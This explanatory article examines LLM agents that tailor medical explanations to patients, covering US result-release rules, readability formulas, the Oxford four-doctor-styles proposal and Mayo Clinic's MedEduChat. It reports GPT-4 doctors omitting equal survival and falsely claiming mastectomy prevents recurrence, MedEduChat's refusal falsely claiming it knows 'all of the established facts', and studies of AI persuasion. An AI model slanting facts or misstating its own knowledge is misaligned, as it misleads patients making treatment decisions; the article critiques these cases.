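# AI agents that tailor medical explanations to individual patients: trust, privacy and consent

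## Why patients misunderstand medical information, and what tailoring means

A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on large amounts of text that writes replies to written or spoken requests. Hospitals, technology companies and patients now use LLMs to explain medical information, such as what a scan found or how two treatments compare. An LLM can describe a diagnosis in clinical terms to a retired nurse and in short, plain sentences to a nervous nineteen-year-old. If it also has access to the patient's electronic health record, the digital file kept by a hospital or clinic, it can take account of the patient's age, other illnesses and current medications. An LLM set up to do this in several steps, such as looking up information in the record and then talking with the patient, is called an agent.

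Patients who misread a result may panic or skip a follow-up scan they need, and those who agree to an operation without understanding it have hardly consented. Tailoring explanations to each patient might help with both problems. But tailoring requires private information, and whoever decides how to do it gains some influence over what patients choose.

### Results that arrive before the doctor

American clinics used to withhold many test results until a doctor had reviewed them. The 21st Century Cures Act, a 2016 federal law, changed that. Its rules, which have applied since April 2021, forbid "information blocking", or interfering with access to electronic health information (Richwine, 2026, *Patient-Reported Experiences With Viewing and Understanding Test Results in Patient Portals*).

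Clinics need not send results out unasked but must respond promptly once a patient asks, according to ONC's *Are actors (for example, health care providers) expected to release test results* (2021), guidance from the federal office for health information technology. Logging in to the patient portal, the website or app where patients see their results, counts as asking. This is slightly looser than the order to release every result at once that press accounts often describe. Still, a clinic that held back all lab results for any length of time so that a doctor could read them first would likely be interfering with access, under ONC's *When would a delay in fulfilling a request for access* (2021). Many clinics therefore made immediate release their default.

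A clinic can probably still delay releasing information if the patient asks, according to ONC's *Can an actor grant a patient’s request to delay the release* (2022), but that guidance lacks the force of law. The US health department proposed a formal exception for patients' preferences in 2024 and moved to withdraw it in December 2025, according to the law firm Reed Smith's *The rise and withdrawal of the requestor preferences exception*. Texas and Kentucky require a 72-hour hold on reports that are reasonably likely to show cancer. As of July 2026, regulators had not publicly penalised any clinic or hospital for information blocking, according to Reed Smith's *Information blocking rules update*.

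In a 2024 national survey of US adults, 4,982 respondents had been offered online access to their records and had had a test in the past year. Of these, 68.6% had seen a result before hearing from a clinician. Among these early viewers, 6.6% rated their understanding of the result as poor, 26.8% understood it "fairly well", and the rest understood it well or very well. Jemar Bather and colleagues reported this analysis in August 2026, and Rutgers Bloustein School's *Lindenfeld et al. Find Most Patients View Test Results Before the Doctor* (2026) describes its methods and main results.

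Digital literacy is roughly a person's ease with devices and with finding things online. Each extra point on the survey's digital literacy scale was associated with a 24% higher prevalence of viewing test results before hearing from a physician and a 37% lower prevalence of poor understanding, according to Medical Economics' *Most patients view test results before hearing from a physician* (2026). Clinicians' communication had a stronger association with understanding. Each extra point for explaining things clearly and involving the patient in decisions was associated with half the prevalence of poor understanding. These are correlations from a single survey, and they cannot show that better explanations caused the better understanding.

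The 6.6% figure also depends on which answers count as not understanding. Richwine used the same survey, counted "fairly well" as a failure to understand, and found that only 66% of early viewers understood their results. By comparison, 89% of patients said that clinicians usually or always explained things clearly during visits. Among people with high digital literacy, 77% reported understanding their results, compared with 53% of those with low digital literacy. Schooling made no clear difference. Nobody tested whether respondents had read their results correctly. A patient who mistakes "positive" on a biopsy report for good news would still report understanding it well, so the true rate of misunderstanding is probably higher than either paper's figure.

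Most patients still want early access. In a survey by Steitz, Turer and colleagues (2023), *Perspectives of patients about immediate access to test results*, most respondents preferred to get results through the portal even before a clinician had discussed them. This was also true of people with abnormal results, though such results were associated with more worry. Early access can go very badly, however. Novant Health's *When test results outpace care* (2026), a hospital group's policy paper opposing the current rules, opens with Minnie Hughes of Charlotte, North Carolina, who learned from her portal that she had stage 3 breast cancer. Richwine found that only 28% of tested patients recalled getting a choice about whether to see results first.

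Patients are confused partly by vocabulary, since radiologists and laboratories write their reports for other clinicians, and partly by missing context. Robert Gluck, who teaches nursing at Hofstra University, told Jones and Shea (2026), in *As more patients access health records online, many come away confused*, that a result has to be read within the patient's larger history. A blood count that the portal flags as low may be already known in one patient but a sign of a new problem in another, and neither can tell which applies from plain language alone. HealthDay (2026) reported that José Pagán, one of Bather's co-authors, suggested that portal developers use AI to summarise results in plain language and make it easy to ask follow-up questions.

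### Health literacy and the school-grade formulas

Health literacy is a person's ability to find, understand and use health information, including numbers. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) estimates that almost a quarter of American adults have low literacy and a third have low numeracy. The average adult reads at an eighth- or ninth-grade level (about ages 13 to 15), and health materials are often written well above that level.

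Writers and researchers usually estimate the difficulty of a text with a readability formula. A common one, the Flesch–Kincaid grade level, comes from work for the US Navy by Kincaid, Fishburne and colleagues (1975), in *Derivation of New Readability Formulas*:

grade = 0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59

Ruth, an invented patient, is 70 and has worn a heart monitor for a week. Her report reads: "The monitor recorded intermittent atrial fibrillation, which increases your risk of stroke." This sentence has 12 words and 26 syllables, so its Flesch-Kincaid grade is 0.39 × 12 + 11.8 × 26/12 − 15.59, or 14.7. Ruth would need a couple of years of college to understand it. A plainer version might be: "The monitor showed that your heart sometimes beats out of rhythm. This makes a stroke more likely." This version has two sentences, 17 words and 22 syllables, which gives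 a grade of 3.0.

The rewrite is clearly better, but the grade is a poor measure of how much better. Joining its two sentences with "which" raises the grade to 6.3, though the text is barely harder to read. Changing "more likely" to "less likely" leaves the grade at 3.0, though the text is now false and could harm Ruth. The rewrite also omits the term "atrial fibrillation", which she will need if she wants to look the condition up or mention it to another doctor.

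AHRQ's *Tip 6. Use Caution With Readability Formulas for Quality Reports* adds that two readability formulas can differ by several grade levels on the same text, and that none measures comprehension. The agency recommends using broad bands, with fourth to sixth grade as easy, seventh to ninth as average, and tenth or above as difficult. A study in which an LLM brings reports down from grade 12 to grade 6 therefore shows that the words and sentences got shorter, but researchers would have to ask patients to learn whether they understood more.

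### Four things that can change

Simplification means rewriting a text in plainer language without using information about the reader. RSNA's *Using AI Could Help Patients Understand Radiology Reports* describes an experiment in which researchers had ChatGPT simplify three lung-scan reports and showed the same rewrites to all 1,815 participants. Tailoring means using information about a person to fit an explanation to them. The plain version of Ruth's report is a simplification, because it would suit any patient with that finding. It becomes tailoring once the writer picks it because Ruth left school at 15, or adds that her blood pressure tablets do not treat the new problem.

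Ruth's doctor now offers her a daily pill that makes blood clot less easily. Suppose that 5 in 100 people like her would have a stroke in the next year without the pill and 2 in 100 would with it, and that the pill would cause a serious bleed in 1 in 100. These figures are invented too. A tailored explanation could vary in four ways.

| What changes | One version | Another version |
|---|---|---|
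| Reading level | "Atrial fibrillation is an arrhythmia that predisposes you to stroke." | "Your heart sometimes beats out of rhythm. That can lead to a stroke." |
| Amount of detail | "A daily pill makes a stroke less likely but can cause bleeding." | The same sentence, then the figures, how the pill works and what to do after a missed dose |
| Style of conversation | Gives the finding and the doctor's advice, then invites questions | Asks first what Ruth knows and what worries her, then gives one fact at a time |
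| Facts or options stressed | "The pill prevents more than half of these strokes." | "Without the pill, 95 in 100 people like you have no stroke this year. The pill can cause serious bleeding." |

Reading level, conversational style and amount of detail mostly affect how easily Ruth takes in the facts, though whoever shortens an explanation must also choose what to leave out. The choice of what to stress directly affects her decision. Both versions in the bottom row are true, but one encourages her to take the pill and the other discourages her.

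Good doctors vary what they emphasize from patient to patient. If Ruth still climbs ladders to prune her fruit trees, her doctor should spend more time on the danger of bleeding after a fall than they would with a patient who seldom leaves the house. An explanation that gave every fact equal weight would bury the ones that matter to her. But most of the ethical risk also comes from emphasis, because patients can't easily notice a slant. Ruth has no other version to compare hers with, and a reviewer who only checked each sentence for errors would miss the slant too. Someone who wanted to steer her could also use the personal information that makes helpful emphasis possible. If her record shows that her mother died of a stroke, a system could use that fact to address a fear she has or to exploit it.

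AHRQ's advice on numbers offers some protection. AHRQ advises clinics to give a risk both ways (how many people will have the side effect and how many will not) and to prefer absolute figures to relative ones. For Ruth, that means "5 in 100 without the pill, 2 in 100 with it" instead of "60% lower". The advice doesn't cover which risks and alternatives to mention.

### Tailoring before language models

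Researchers tailored health information for decades before LLMs. Typically, a person filled in a questionnaire, and a computer program used fixed rules to pick paragraphs from a library and combine them into a letter, a booklet or, later, a web page. A smoker who ticked "afraid of gaining weight" got the paragraph about weight. Experts wrote every paragraph in advance, so they could check all of them.

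An early review, *How effective is tailored print communication?* (Skinner, Campbell and colleagues, 1999), found that people read and remembered tailored print more than untailored print, and thought it more relevant or credible. In six of the eight studies that compared the two directly, the tailored version led to more behaviour change.

The best-known estimate of how tailoring affects health behaviour comes from *Does tailoring matter?* (Noar, Benac and Harris, 2007), a meta-analysis that statistically pooled 57 studies with 58,454 participants. The average effect was a correlation of r = 0.074, or about 0.15 of a standard deviation. In an evenly divided trial where half of all participants changed their behaviour, this would mean that about 54 in 100 people with tailored material changed, compared with 46 in 100 of the others. The effect is small, but perhaps worthwhile when a letter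 costs little and goes to many thousands of people. It also varied considerably with the behaviour, the comparison material and the number of contacts, among other factors.

LLMs remove the need for the library. *When a Story Feels Like Mine* (Quan, Olalere and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini wrote stories for older adults. The model used each person's questionnaire answers about a health habit to infer what kind of support they needed, then chose a strategy, such as never skipping a walk two days running. It then wrote a short first-person story about someone who had tried that strategy. The 31 participants rated these stories as more relevant and more relatable than two fixed ones. However, both fixed stories were about eating, so a participant who wanted to walk more was also comparing a story about walking with stories about eating.

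An LLM writes a new text for each patient, so nobody can check every text beforehand, as the letter-writers could, and any of them may contain a hallucination, a statement that the source or the facts do not support. The older research also measured success mainly by whether people changed their behaviour. That suits a letter to smokers, because nearly everyone agrees that they should quit. Ruth's decision has no agreed right answer, so if tailored explanations led more patients to take the pill, that alone would not show that they had chosen well.

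### Consent and influence

The usual standard for a choice like hers is informed consent to the procedure. For consent to be valid, the patient must be able to make the decision, someone must disclose the risks, benefits and alternatives, she must understand them, and she must then agree without coercion or improper pressure. How much a doctor has to disclose varies with local law. AHRQ reminds clinics that a consent form is not legally binding if the patient signed it without understanding it. Tailoring can help meet one of these conditions while weakening another. A shorter, friendlier explanation may improve Ruth's understanding of what it covers but disclose less, or press her towards one answer.

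Four terms for kinds of influence recur in this debate. Framing is presenting the same facts in different words or order, which can change what people choose. Some framing is unavoidable, since Ruth has to hear first about either the 2 people who have a stroke or the 98 who don't. A nudge presents options in a way that predictably shifts choices without removing any option, such as listing the pill at the top. Persuasion is influence through reasons that the person can examine and reject, such as "I would take it, because a stroke would probably do you more lasting harm than a bleed." Manipulation is influence that bypasses a person's reasoning.

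The borders are not sharp, and philosophers disagree about how many nudges are also manipulation. Deception is easier to classify. In an experiment approved by a university ethics board, Quan and colleagues presented their generated stories as posts by older people in online communities, and did not tell participants beforehand that a program had written them. If a clinic sent Ruth an invented woman's story as if it were real, to persuade her to take the pill, it would be manipulating her.

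Paternalism means replacing a person's choice with one's own judgement of what is good for them. A system that didn't mention bleeding to Ruth because it judged the pill better for her would be paternalistic, even if that judgement was correct and the omission was meant to help her.

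## The Oxford proposal: patients choose how an AI doctor speaks

Some doctors tell patients what to do, others give the facts and wait for the patient to decide, and patients mostly take whichever doctor the clinic assigns them. In *Which AI doctor would you like to see?* (2025), Hazem Zohny, Jemima Allen, Dominic Wilkinson and Julian Savulescu, a group of medical ethicists based mainly at Oxford, proposed that patients should choose the style themselves and that an LLM should then talk to them in it. The paper combines a philosophical argument with a small demonstration using GPT-4, an OpenAI model that newer ones have since replaced.

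### Four kinds of doctor

The styles come from Ezekiel and Linda Emanuel's *Four Models of the Physician-Patient Relationship* (1992), which describes four idealised doctors. The doctors differ in what they owe the patient and in how they understand her autonomy.

The paternalistic doctor acts as a guardian. He decides which treatment would do the patient most good, then presents "selected information that will encourage the patient to consent" to it. This approach assumes that they both agree on what is good for her. Her autonomy consists only of agreeing to his choice, and she may not do so until afterwards.

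The informative doctor is a technical expert who supplies all the relevant facts, recommends nothing, and carries out whatever the patient chooses. The assumption is that the patient already knows what she values and lacks only information, and autonomy here means her control over the decision.

The interpretive doctor gives the same facts but expects the patient's values to be vague or in conflict. Emanuel and Emanuel's example is a 65-year-old woman who had decided against more chemotherapy if her leukaemia came back, then relapsed a few months before the birth of her first grandchild. Autonomy here means self-understanding, so the doctor helps her work out what she wants and suggests the treatment that fits, without judging her values.

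The deliberative doctor judges the patient's values. Like a friend or teacher, he argues that some health-related values are worth more than others and tries to persuade the patient without coercing them. On this view, autonomy is moral self-development.

Emanuel and Emanuel thought each model was right for some situations. The paternalistic model suits emergencies, and the informative model may suit a walk-in centre where doctor and patient will never meet again. For ordinary care they preferred the deliberative model, because people can reflect on their desires and revise them, and a doctor who only takes orders doesn't help them do that. An obvious objection is that doctors have no special knowledge of how to rank values, and that persuasion can easily become paternalism. Emanuel and Emanuel answered that persuasion leaves the decision with the patient, and that patients already choose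 doctors partly for their values, as when a pregnant woman looks for an obstetrician who orders few prenatal tests.

### One tumour, four conversations

The 1992 paper illustrates the models with a 43-year-old woman who has a 3.5 cm breast tumour. The cancer is a type that responds to hormone therapy and has not spread to her lymph nodes. She has recently divorced and gone back to work as a legal aide. She can have a lumpectomy, which removes the tumour and a margin of tissue around it, or a mastectomy, which removes the whole breast. The informative doctor tells her that lumpectomy with radiation and mastectomy give the same overall survival, about 80% after ten years. Lumpectomy without radiation carries a 30% to 40% chance that a tumour will return in the breast.

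For each of the four models, Zohny and colleagues gave GPT-4 this case and the 1992 description of the model, and told it to write a conversation between the patient and a doctor who follows that model. They printed excerpts from the results.

| Style | Advice from the 1992 doctor | Advice from GPT-4's doctor | What GPT-4's doctor stresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paternalistic | Lumpectomy with radiation, then chemotherapy | Mastectomy, then hormone therapy | Removing all the cancer; the danger of delay |
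| Informative | None | None | Lumpectomy is less invasive but usually needs radiation; mastectomy has a longer recovery but may bring "peace of mind" |
| Interpretive | Lumpectomy with radiation, no chemotherapy | Surgery and hormone therapy, perhaps radiation, no chemotherapy | The side effects of chemotherapy and the disruption to her work |
| Deliberative | Radiation, and joining a trial of chemotherapy | Lumpectomy with radiation, and hormone therapy | Lumpectomy keeps most of the breast; mastectomy lowers the risk of recurrence |

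The choice of style is supposed to affect how the doctor talks, but here it also changes which operation the doctor recommends. GPT-4's paternalistic doctor calls mastectomy the most definitive option and says it prevents any possibility of recurrence, which no operation can do. The paternalistic doctor of 1992 is just as bossy but recommends lumpectomy, because survival is equal and the cosmetic result is better. So the preference for mastectomy came from GPT-4 rather than from the paternalistic style.

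In the printed excerpts, none of GPT-4's four doctors mentions that survival is equal, which is arguably the fact the woman needs most. The informative and deliberative doctors both mention "peace of mind", and without that fact she could easily take the remark to mean that keeping her breast raises her chance of dying.

The interpretive conversation has a similar gap. The doctor raises the side effects of chemotherapy but not what it might do for the woman's survival, then sums up her values as a wish to avoid chemotherapy. Emanuel and Emanuel had warned that human doctors might impose their own values in this way while claiming to describe the patient's. GPT-4's deliberative doctor hardly deliberates. The prompt told the doctor to suggest why some values are worthier than others, but GPT-4's doctor asks which values matter most to the woman and picks an operation to match. The doctor in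 the 1992 paper does argue for particular values, urging her to join a trial partly for the sake of future patients.

Zohny and colleagues were more impressed. They compared the transcripts with the features of each of the four models and concluded that GPT-4 could adapt to all of them. That seems fair as a claim about manner, but they did not compare the medical facts in the transcripts. They acknowledge that they used a single case and that GPT-4 gives different answers to the same prompt. One conversation per style therefore can't show that the paternalistic setting would usually favour mastectomy. In a blog post, *The doctor will speak as you prefer?*, they add that they had not formally assessed the outputs or tried them with patients.

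GPT-4 also wrote the patient's lines. It invented children the original case does not mention and made her agreeable and articulate. A frightened woman who misheard the diagnosis would be a harder test. The demonstration therefore does not show whether real patients would understand more or choose better. A newer model might well get the survival figures right, but the paternalistic style would still involve selective emphasis because Emanuel and Emanuel included it in their definition.

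### Machine paternalism

The proposal is partly a response to an older complaint about medical AI. McDougall (2019), in *Computer knows best?*, examined IBM's Watson for Oncology, a system that ranked cancer treatments for doctors. Watson, which was trained by oncologists at a New York cancer hospital, used the patient's record and the medical literature to sort treatments into green, amber and red. The ranking was based on a single value, length of life. Some patients would trade months of life for fewer side effects, but their wishes were considered only after the list was made, and nothing in the list prompted anyone to notice that it rested on a value. McDougall feared a return to "doctor knows best" with a computer in the doctor's place. She argued for "value-flexible" AI, in which the patient's priorities drive the ranking from the start.

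Savulescu and colleagues called the problem "machine paternalism" in *Ethics of AI in Medicine* (2024), but they thought McDougall's remedy went further than necessary. If doctors know what a system maximises, they can explain this to patients and ask what matters to them. That answer works only while a doctor mediates between the system and the patient. The 2025 paper, which Savulescu also co-wrote, suggests that LLMs could become the primary tool for exploring values, at least for patients who want to go into depth, and McDougall's worry would apply again to those patients.

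Letting the patient choose a style does not fully address this concern. A woman who picks GPT-4's paternalistic doctor gets one who puts avoiding recurrence above everything else, but the menu doesn't mention that priority. Researchers could look for such hidden priorities with the method of *The Value Sensitivity Gap* (2026). A model gets the same case with and without a sentence from the patient, such as a preference for quality of life over length of life, and rates the aggressiveness of its recommended treatment from 1 to 5. Running this test in each of the four styles would show whether each style responds to the patient's values or only sounds as if it does.

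### The argument from autonomy

Zohny and colleagues note that patients want different kinds of conversations with their doctors. Some want to discuss their values at length, while others find this overwhelming and want an expert to guide them. Patients with low health literacy may need repeated explanations in simple language, which would annoy a patient who wants the data quickly. The same person may want different things in an emergency and at a routine check-up. Doctors could ask each patient which style they prefer, but many lack the time or skill to switch. An LLM can switch immediately, so a patient can try several styles in an afternoon. Patients have an autonomy-based reason to want a say in how people discuss their health with them, so the paper concludes that offering this choice would enhance autonomy "at least in that regard".

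Choosing a style from a menu fits the informative model of autonomy, in which the patient knows what she wants and the expert supplies it. Emanuel and Emanuel rejected that as a full account, arguing that people are often unsure what they want. A patient may be as unsure about styles as about treatments. Zohny and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty and answer that patients can discover their preferences by trying the styles out. That is reasonable for someone with a slow-growing disease and time to try several styles, but less helpful to someone who got a cancer diagnosis this morning and may simply stay with the first style that calms her down.

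The hardest case is a patient who chooses the paternalistic doctor. *Ethics of AI in Medicine* defines strong paternalism as acting in a competent patient's interests without her consent. By that definition, telling a patient what to do is not paternalism if she has asked for it. People often hand over decisions to lawyers, mechanics and doctors, and refusing to let a patient do so because she ought to decide for herself would itself be paternalistic.

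A patient who taps a button marked "directive" may want a firm recommendation, which the AI doctor can give while still telling her that the two operations give equal survival and that she is free to disagree. Or she may be agreeing to let it withhold facts that count against its recommendation, though few patients would realise they had agreed to that. Her consent would be more meaningful if the system explained this first and let her change her mind at any point. She would also need some reason to trust the AI's judgement, since GPT-4 had only a few lines about a tumour, while a family doctor who had known her for twenty years might know what is good for her.

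A designer could avoid much of the problem by separating the facts from the style. Every style would give the same short list of facts, including the main alternatives and their survival rates. The patient would choose whether the AI doctor recommends something, how much it asks about her life, and how hard it argues.

### Would patients pick the style that suits their mistakes?

Zohny and colleagues acknowledge that their proposal could create what they call an echo chamber effect. A patient who values independence might choose the informative doctor and never have a false belief challenged. A hesitant patient might choose the paternalistic or deliberative doctor and become even more deferential. Patients now get their doctors by chance, which at least exposes them to a variety of doctors, some of whom will challenge their habits.

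They reply that forcing patients to adapt to whichever doctor they get is hard to defend, and that this lottery is unfair to patients from marginalised groups or with low health literacy, who may struggle most with an ill-fitting style. This is a good argument against the lottery, but it doesn't show that patients who choose a style would avoid the echo chamber. They also reply that an LLM can teach patients about the trade-offs, and they built a version of ChatGPT that does this before the patient picks a style. Such a warning might help the deferential patient, who can recognise herself in it, but it would do little for someone with a false belief, since she doesn't know she has one.

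The part of the objection about errors looks easier to fix than Zohny and colleagues allow. Emanuel and Emanuel's informative model requires the doctor to provide all the relevant facts, which can include correcting a patient's mistaken belief about how radiation works. To do this, the system would have to ask patients what they already believe, whatever style they had chosen. Deference is harder to fix, because deferential patients come to be told what to do. Zohny and colleagues also suggest a devil's advocate LLM that argues against the patient's preferences, but the patients who most needed it would probably be the last to select it. No patients have yet used the system in a trial, so how often any of this would happen is unknown.

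### Does personal information make an LLM more persuasive?

The paper's other worry is manipulation. A deliberative doctor tries to persuade, and Zohny and colleagues say it is unclear when an LLM with that instruction would stop giving reasons and begin exploiting biases, or citing only the studies that favour one treatment. Their own wording blurs the line. The blog post describes the deliberative doctor as one who "nudges you toward the best choice", whereas Emanuel and Emanuel meant open argument. (Whether a nudge would invalidate the patient's consent is a separate dispute.)

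As evidence of the danger, they cite a debate experiment in which they say GPT-4 was 87% more likely to change someone's mind than a human with the same personal information. The published paper, *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), gives a different number for a different comparison. In the experiment, 900 people in the US held ten-minute written debates with either GPT-4 or another person on political and social questions, such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Some opponents saw the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

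| Comparison | Change in odds of agreeing more with the opponent | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with personal details, against a human without | +81.2% | +26.0% to +160.7% |
| GPT-4 without, against a human without | +21.9% | −16.2% to +77.3% |
| Human with, against a human without | −15.7% | −42.2% to +23.0% |
| GPT-4 with, against GPT-4 without | +48.7% | −2.9% to +127.6% |

The headline figure of 81.2% is an increase in the odds of agreement, not in the number of people persuaded. Suppose a human debater would bring 50 in 100 people to a given level of agreement, which is odds of 1. Raising the odds by 81.2% gives 1.812, or about 64 in 100 people (1.812 / 2.812). If the human would have persuaded 20 in 100, the same increase in odds gives about 31. Both effects are sizeable, but neither is close to an 81% increase in the number of people persuaded.

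The figure also does not isolate the effect of personal details, because it compares GPT-4 with the details to a human without them. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) mistakenly cites 81.2% as the gain from personalisation. The last row isolates the effect by comparing GPT-4 with the details to GPT-4 without them. The original paper reported that difference as statistically significant, but in September 2026 Salvi and colleagues published an *Author Correction* saying that they had made a calculation error and that the correct p-value is 0.07. The data are compatible with a large benefit from six personal details and also with none.

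A much larger experiment suggests that personalisation has only a small effect on persuasion. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) describes how 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with one of 19 LLMs, including GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, and rated their agreement with a political statement on a 100-point scale. Giving the LLM information about the person, such as their initial view and their reasons for it, added 0.43 percentage points to the average shift in opinion, and no method of personalising added more than 1 point. Telling the LLM to rely on facts and evidence had a bigger effect, shifting opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when it was simply told to be persuasive. The methods that made LLMs more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

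This complicates the worry about the deliberative doctor. Patients may be wary of a doctor who argues with them about values, but a doctor who sounds purely informative can still give them one-sided facts. The LLMs in the experiment were instructed to persuade people of a set position, and an informative doctor should have no such instructions. But if such a doctor developed a slant, as GPT-4's seems to have done with "peace of mind", the informative style would offer patients little protection.

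Results from other studies are mixed. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), personalised appeals for donations raised more than generic ones in one experiment but not the other, and appeals personalised to the wrong sort of person did worse than both. Style may affect people's trust more than their choices. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) cites experiments on charitable giving in which changing an LLM's emotional language and apparent personality altered people's trust and empathy but did not consistently change how much they gave. If patients respond the same way, a well-chosen style could lead them to trust an AI doctor more even if its advice were no better.

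Zohny and colleagues also ask what effect repeated conversations would have. In *Tailored to you* (2026), a Google DeepMind study, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues had 992 people discuss relationship advice with an LLM on five consecutive days. The LLM had intake survey answers from some participants, summaries of earlier conversations with others, and no such information about the rest. How close people felt to the LLM, and how competent and useful they found it, depended more on repeated use than on personalisation. Personalisation did make some difference to how they sought advice and shared information.

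None of these experiments gave the LLM a medical record or involved a decision about the participant's own treatment. Knowing that Ruth's mother died of a stroke would help an LLM persuade her much more than knowing her age or party affiliation. But a patient choosing an operation has more reason to seek a second opinion than a paid volunteer debating school uniforms.

As safeguards, Zohny and colleagues suggest disclaimers, encouragement to talk to a human clinician, and a second LLM that checks whether the first has become manipulative. Talking to a clinician is probably the most valuable of these, though it takes some of the time the AI doctor was meant to save. A patient who reads a disclaimer learns that the explanation may be slanted, but not where. A second LLM could catch false statements, but to catch omissions it would need a list of what the patient should hear. For the woman with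 the breast tumour, that list would start with the equal survival rates.

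## Mayo Clinic's MedEduChat: an agent that reads the patient's record

MedEduChat, an agent that Mayo Clinic researchers built for men with prostate cancer, looks up the patient's diagnosis, test results and clinical notes before it answers him. GPT-4 had only a short description of the case when it played the four doctors for Zohny and colleagues. *Personalizing prostate cancer education for patients using an EHR-Integrated LLM agent* (Hao, Holmes and colleagues, 2025) describes MedEduChat's design and a first study with 15 patients. The agent ran on GPT-4o, a successor to GPT-4 that is now outdated, but the same design could use a newer model.

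The clinic already had an online course on prostate cancer, which takes about 20 minutes and is the same for everyone. For an earlier paper on the project, *Outlining the Borders for LLM Applications in Patient Education* (2024), Hao, Holmes and colleagues surveyed 204 men who had finished the course. Most found it helpful, but some still had questions about their own case. The team then interviewed three clinicians, three AI specialists and three patient advocates about what a chatbot should do.

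### From a question to an answer

Suppose a man wants to know what his PSA level means. PSA, or prostate-specific antigen, is a protein that doctors measure in the blood to help detect prostate cancer and check whether treatment has worked.

He first types in his patient number. GPT-4o can get data from the hospital's databases only by calling retrieval functions, small programs that each fetch one kind of record. The agent's instructions define nine, covering demographics, diagnoses, treatments, clinical notes, radiology and pathology reports, portal messages and appointments. When GPT-4o calls one, a server looks up the man's entries and adds them to the conversation as text. GPT-4o then uses that text to write its answer, so it can both explain what PSA is and list his own results by date.

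The functions find records by fixed rules, using keywords and labels such as a note's date and type. Many other systems use vector search, which retrieves passages that seem close in meaning to the question. The Mayo team preferred rules because rules tie each retrieved item to a known medical term or field, which makes irrelevant results less likely. But doctors write notes differently, and Hao and colleagues acknowledge that retrieval may work less well for some patients. A conversation can also hold at most 95,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). Beyond that, the program deletes the oldest material first, which could include the original biopsy report of a man with a long history.

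To find out what the patient wants to know, MedEduChat offers him three opening questions: what prostate cancer is and how serious it is, how doctors treat it, and what the risk factors are. He can pick one or type his own. After each answer, the agent suggests a more detailed question or the next topic. It also tells him in its first message that he can ask for less jargon or shorter answers at any time.

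Hao and colleagues call the agent "closed-domain", meaning that it should use only the patient's record and approved material, such as Mayo's pages and the guidelines of the National Comprehensive Cancer Network, an alliance of US cancer centres. As they describe it, this limit is a set of instructions to GPT-4o, which still has what it learned about prostate cancer in training. They write that MedEduChat answers only after "thorough fact-checking", but in their methods section they describe no separate program or person that checks an answer before the patient sees it.

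MedEduChat answered some questions with a stock refusal. One man asked about his survival rate, another whether he should give up whole milk, and a third about the risk factors for polycythaemia, an excess of red blood cells. Wei Liu, the senior researcher, lists all three as common questions in UroToday's *Personalizing Prostate Cancer Education for Patients Using an EHR-Integrated LLM Agent*. The refusal sensibly referred patients to their healthcare provider, but it began with the claim that the model was trained on "all of the established facts in medical science about prostate cancer". That is untrue of any LLM, and a patient could easily conclude from it that nobody knows the answer. The man who had asked about polycythaemia said it was "good to know that it is unresolved yet". If he meant his question about the risk factors, he was mistaken, because doctors know a good deal about them.

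### Where clinicians come in

Clinicians helped design MedEduChat and later graded its answers, but did not approve the answers before patients read them. During the study, a researcher watched each session on a shared screen and could interrupt if something went wrong. For later versions, Hao and colleagues propose filtering questions, auditing answers and passing worrying cases to a named reviewer within a set time. According to Mayo Clinic's announcement, the team has already incorporated a "multilayer approach", but in the paper these safeguards are mostly planned.

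*Applications of Large Language Models in Radiation Oncology* (Ding, Holmes and colleagues, 2026), a review from the same Mayo group, adds that such agents should have access only to the records a task requires and clear routes for referring urgent symptoms to staff. These safeguards take staff time. For *Integrating Large Language Models Into Patient Health Education*, Tang and Xie (2026) interviewed 16 nurses at a Chinese hospital for blood diseases who had worked with an LLM-assisted system for patient education. The nurses found it made giving information more efficient but also created extra checking.

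### When the record has a gap

The 2024 paper includes an edited chat between MedEduChat and one patient. The stage of his prostate cancer appears as "Not specified". When he asks about his PSA, the agent lists a value at diagnosis, a low point "after initial treatment" and then two rises. Later it tells him "you have not undergone any therapy yet".

These statements contradict each other. Probably the treatment function returned nothing, and GPT-4o took this to mean that he had not been treated. The design makes this mistake easy, because the program leaves out missing information instead of marking it as missing. The patient then asked whether surgery plus radiotherapy would be a good combination for him, and MedEduChat answered as if he were choosing his first treatment. But a PSA that rises after treatment can mean that the cancer has come back, which raises different questions.

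One clinician who graded the chats warned that records contain "manual errors, confusing abbreviations, or missing data". Ding and colleagues discuss filling in missing data with statistical estimates. That might be acceptable in research on thousands of patients, but a man should not get an explanation based on an estimated cancer stage. The agent could instead have told him that it found no record of treatment and asked whether that was right.

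### What a study of 15 patients can show

Between May 2024 and April 2025, 15 men whose cancer had not spread to distant parts of the body used MedEduChat for 20 to 30 minutes each. Before and after, they filled in a four-item questionnaire about how confident they felt in dealing with their cancer. Three clinicians then rated 85 of the agent's answers on a scale from 1 to 3. The answers came from only 12 of the men because the other three declined to share their chats.

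| Measure | Rated by | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Usability | Patients | 83.7 of 100 |
| Health confidence | Patients | 9.9 before and 13.9 after, of 16 |
| Correctness | Clinicians | 2.9 of 3 |
| Completeness | Clinicians | 2.7 of 3 |
| Readiness to show patients | Clinicians | 2.7 of 3 |
| Safety | Clinicians | 2.7 of 3 |
| Personalisation | Clinicians | 2.3 of 3 |

Confidence rose by an average of 4.0 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.1 to 6.9, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. But without a control group, nobody can tell how much of the gain came from the agent. A good leaflet or half an hour of attention from a friendly researcher might have done as well. The first seven men, whose results the 2024 paper gives separately, gained only 1.1 points on what the researchers then described as a 12-point scale, so most of the average gain must have come from the eight who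 joined later. Those eight seem to have liked the agent less, since their usability scores work out at about 76, compared with 93 for the first seven.

The study also didn't test understanding, and patients can feel more confident without understanding more. The man who was told he had had no treatment, for example, might also have left feeling more confident. Encouragingly, three participants did say the agent had corrected false beliefs they held.

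The average safety rating of 2.7 doesn't show how bad the worst few answers were, which matters more for safety than the average. It could mean that 30% of the ratings were a 2, or that 15% were a 1, the worst possible score.

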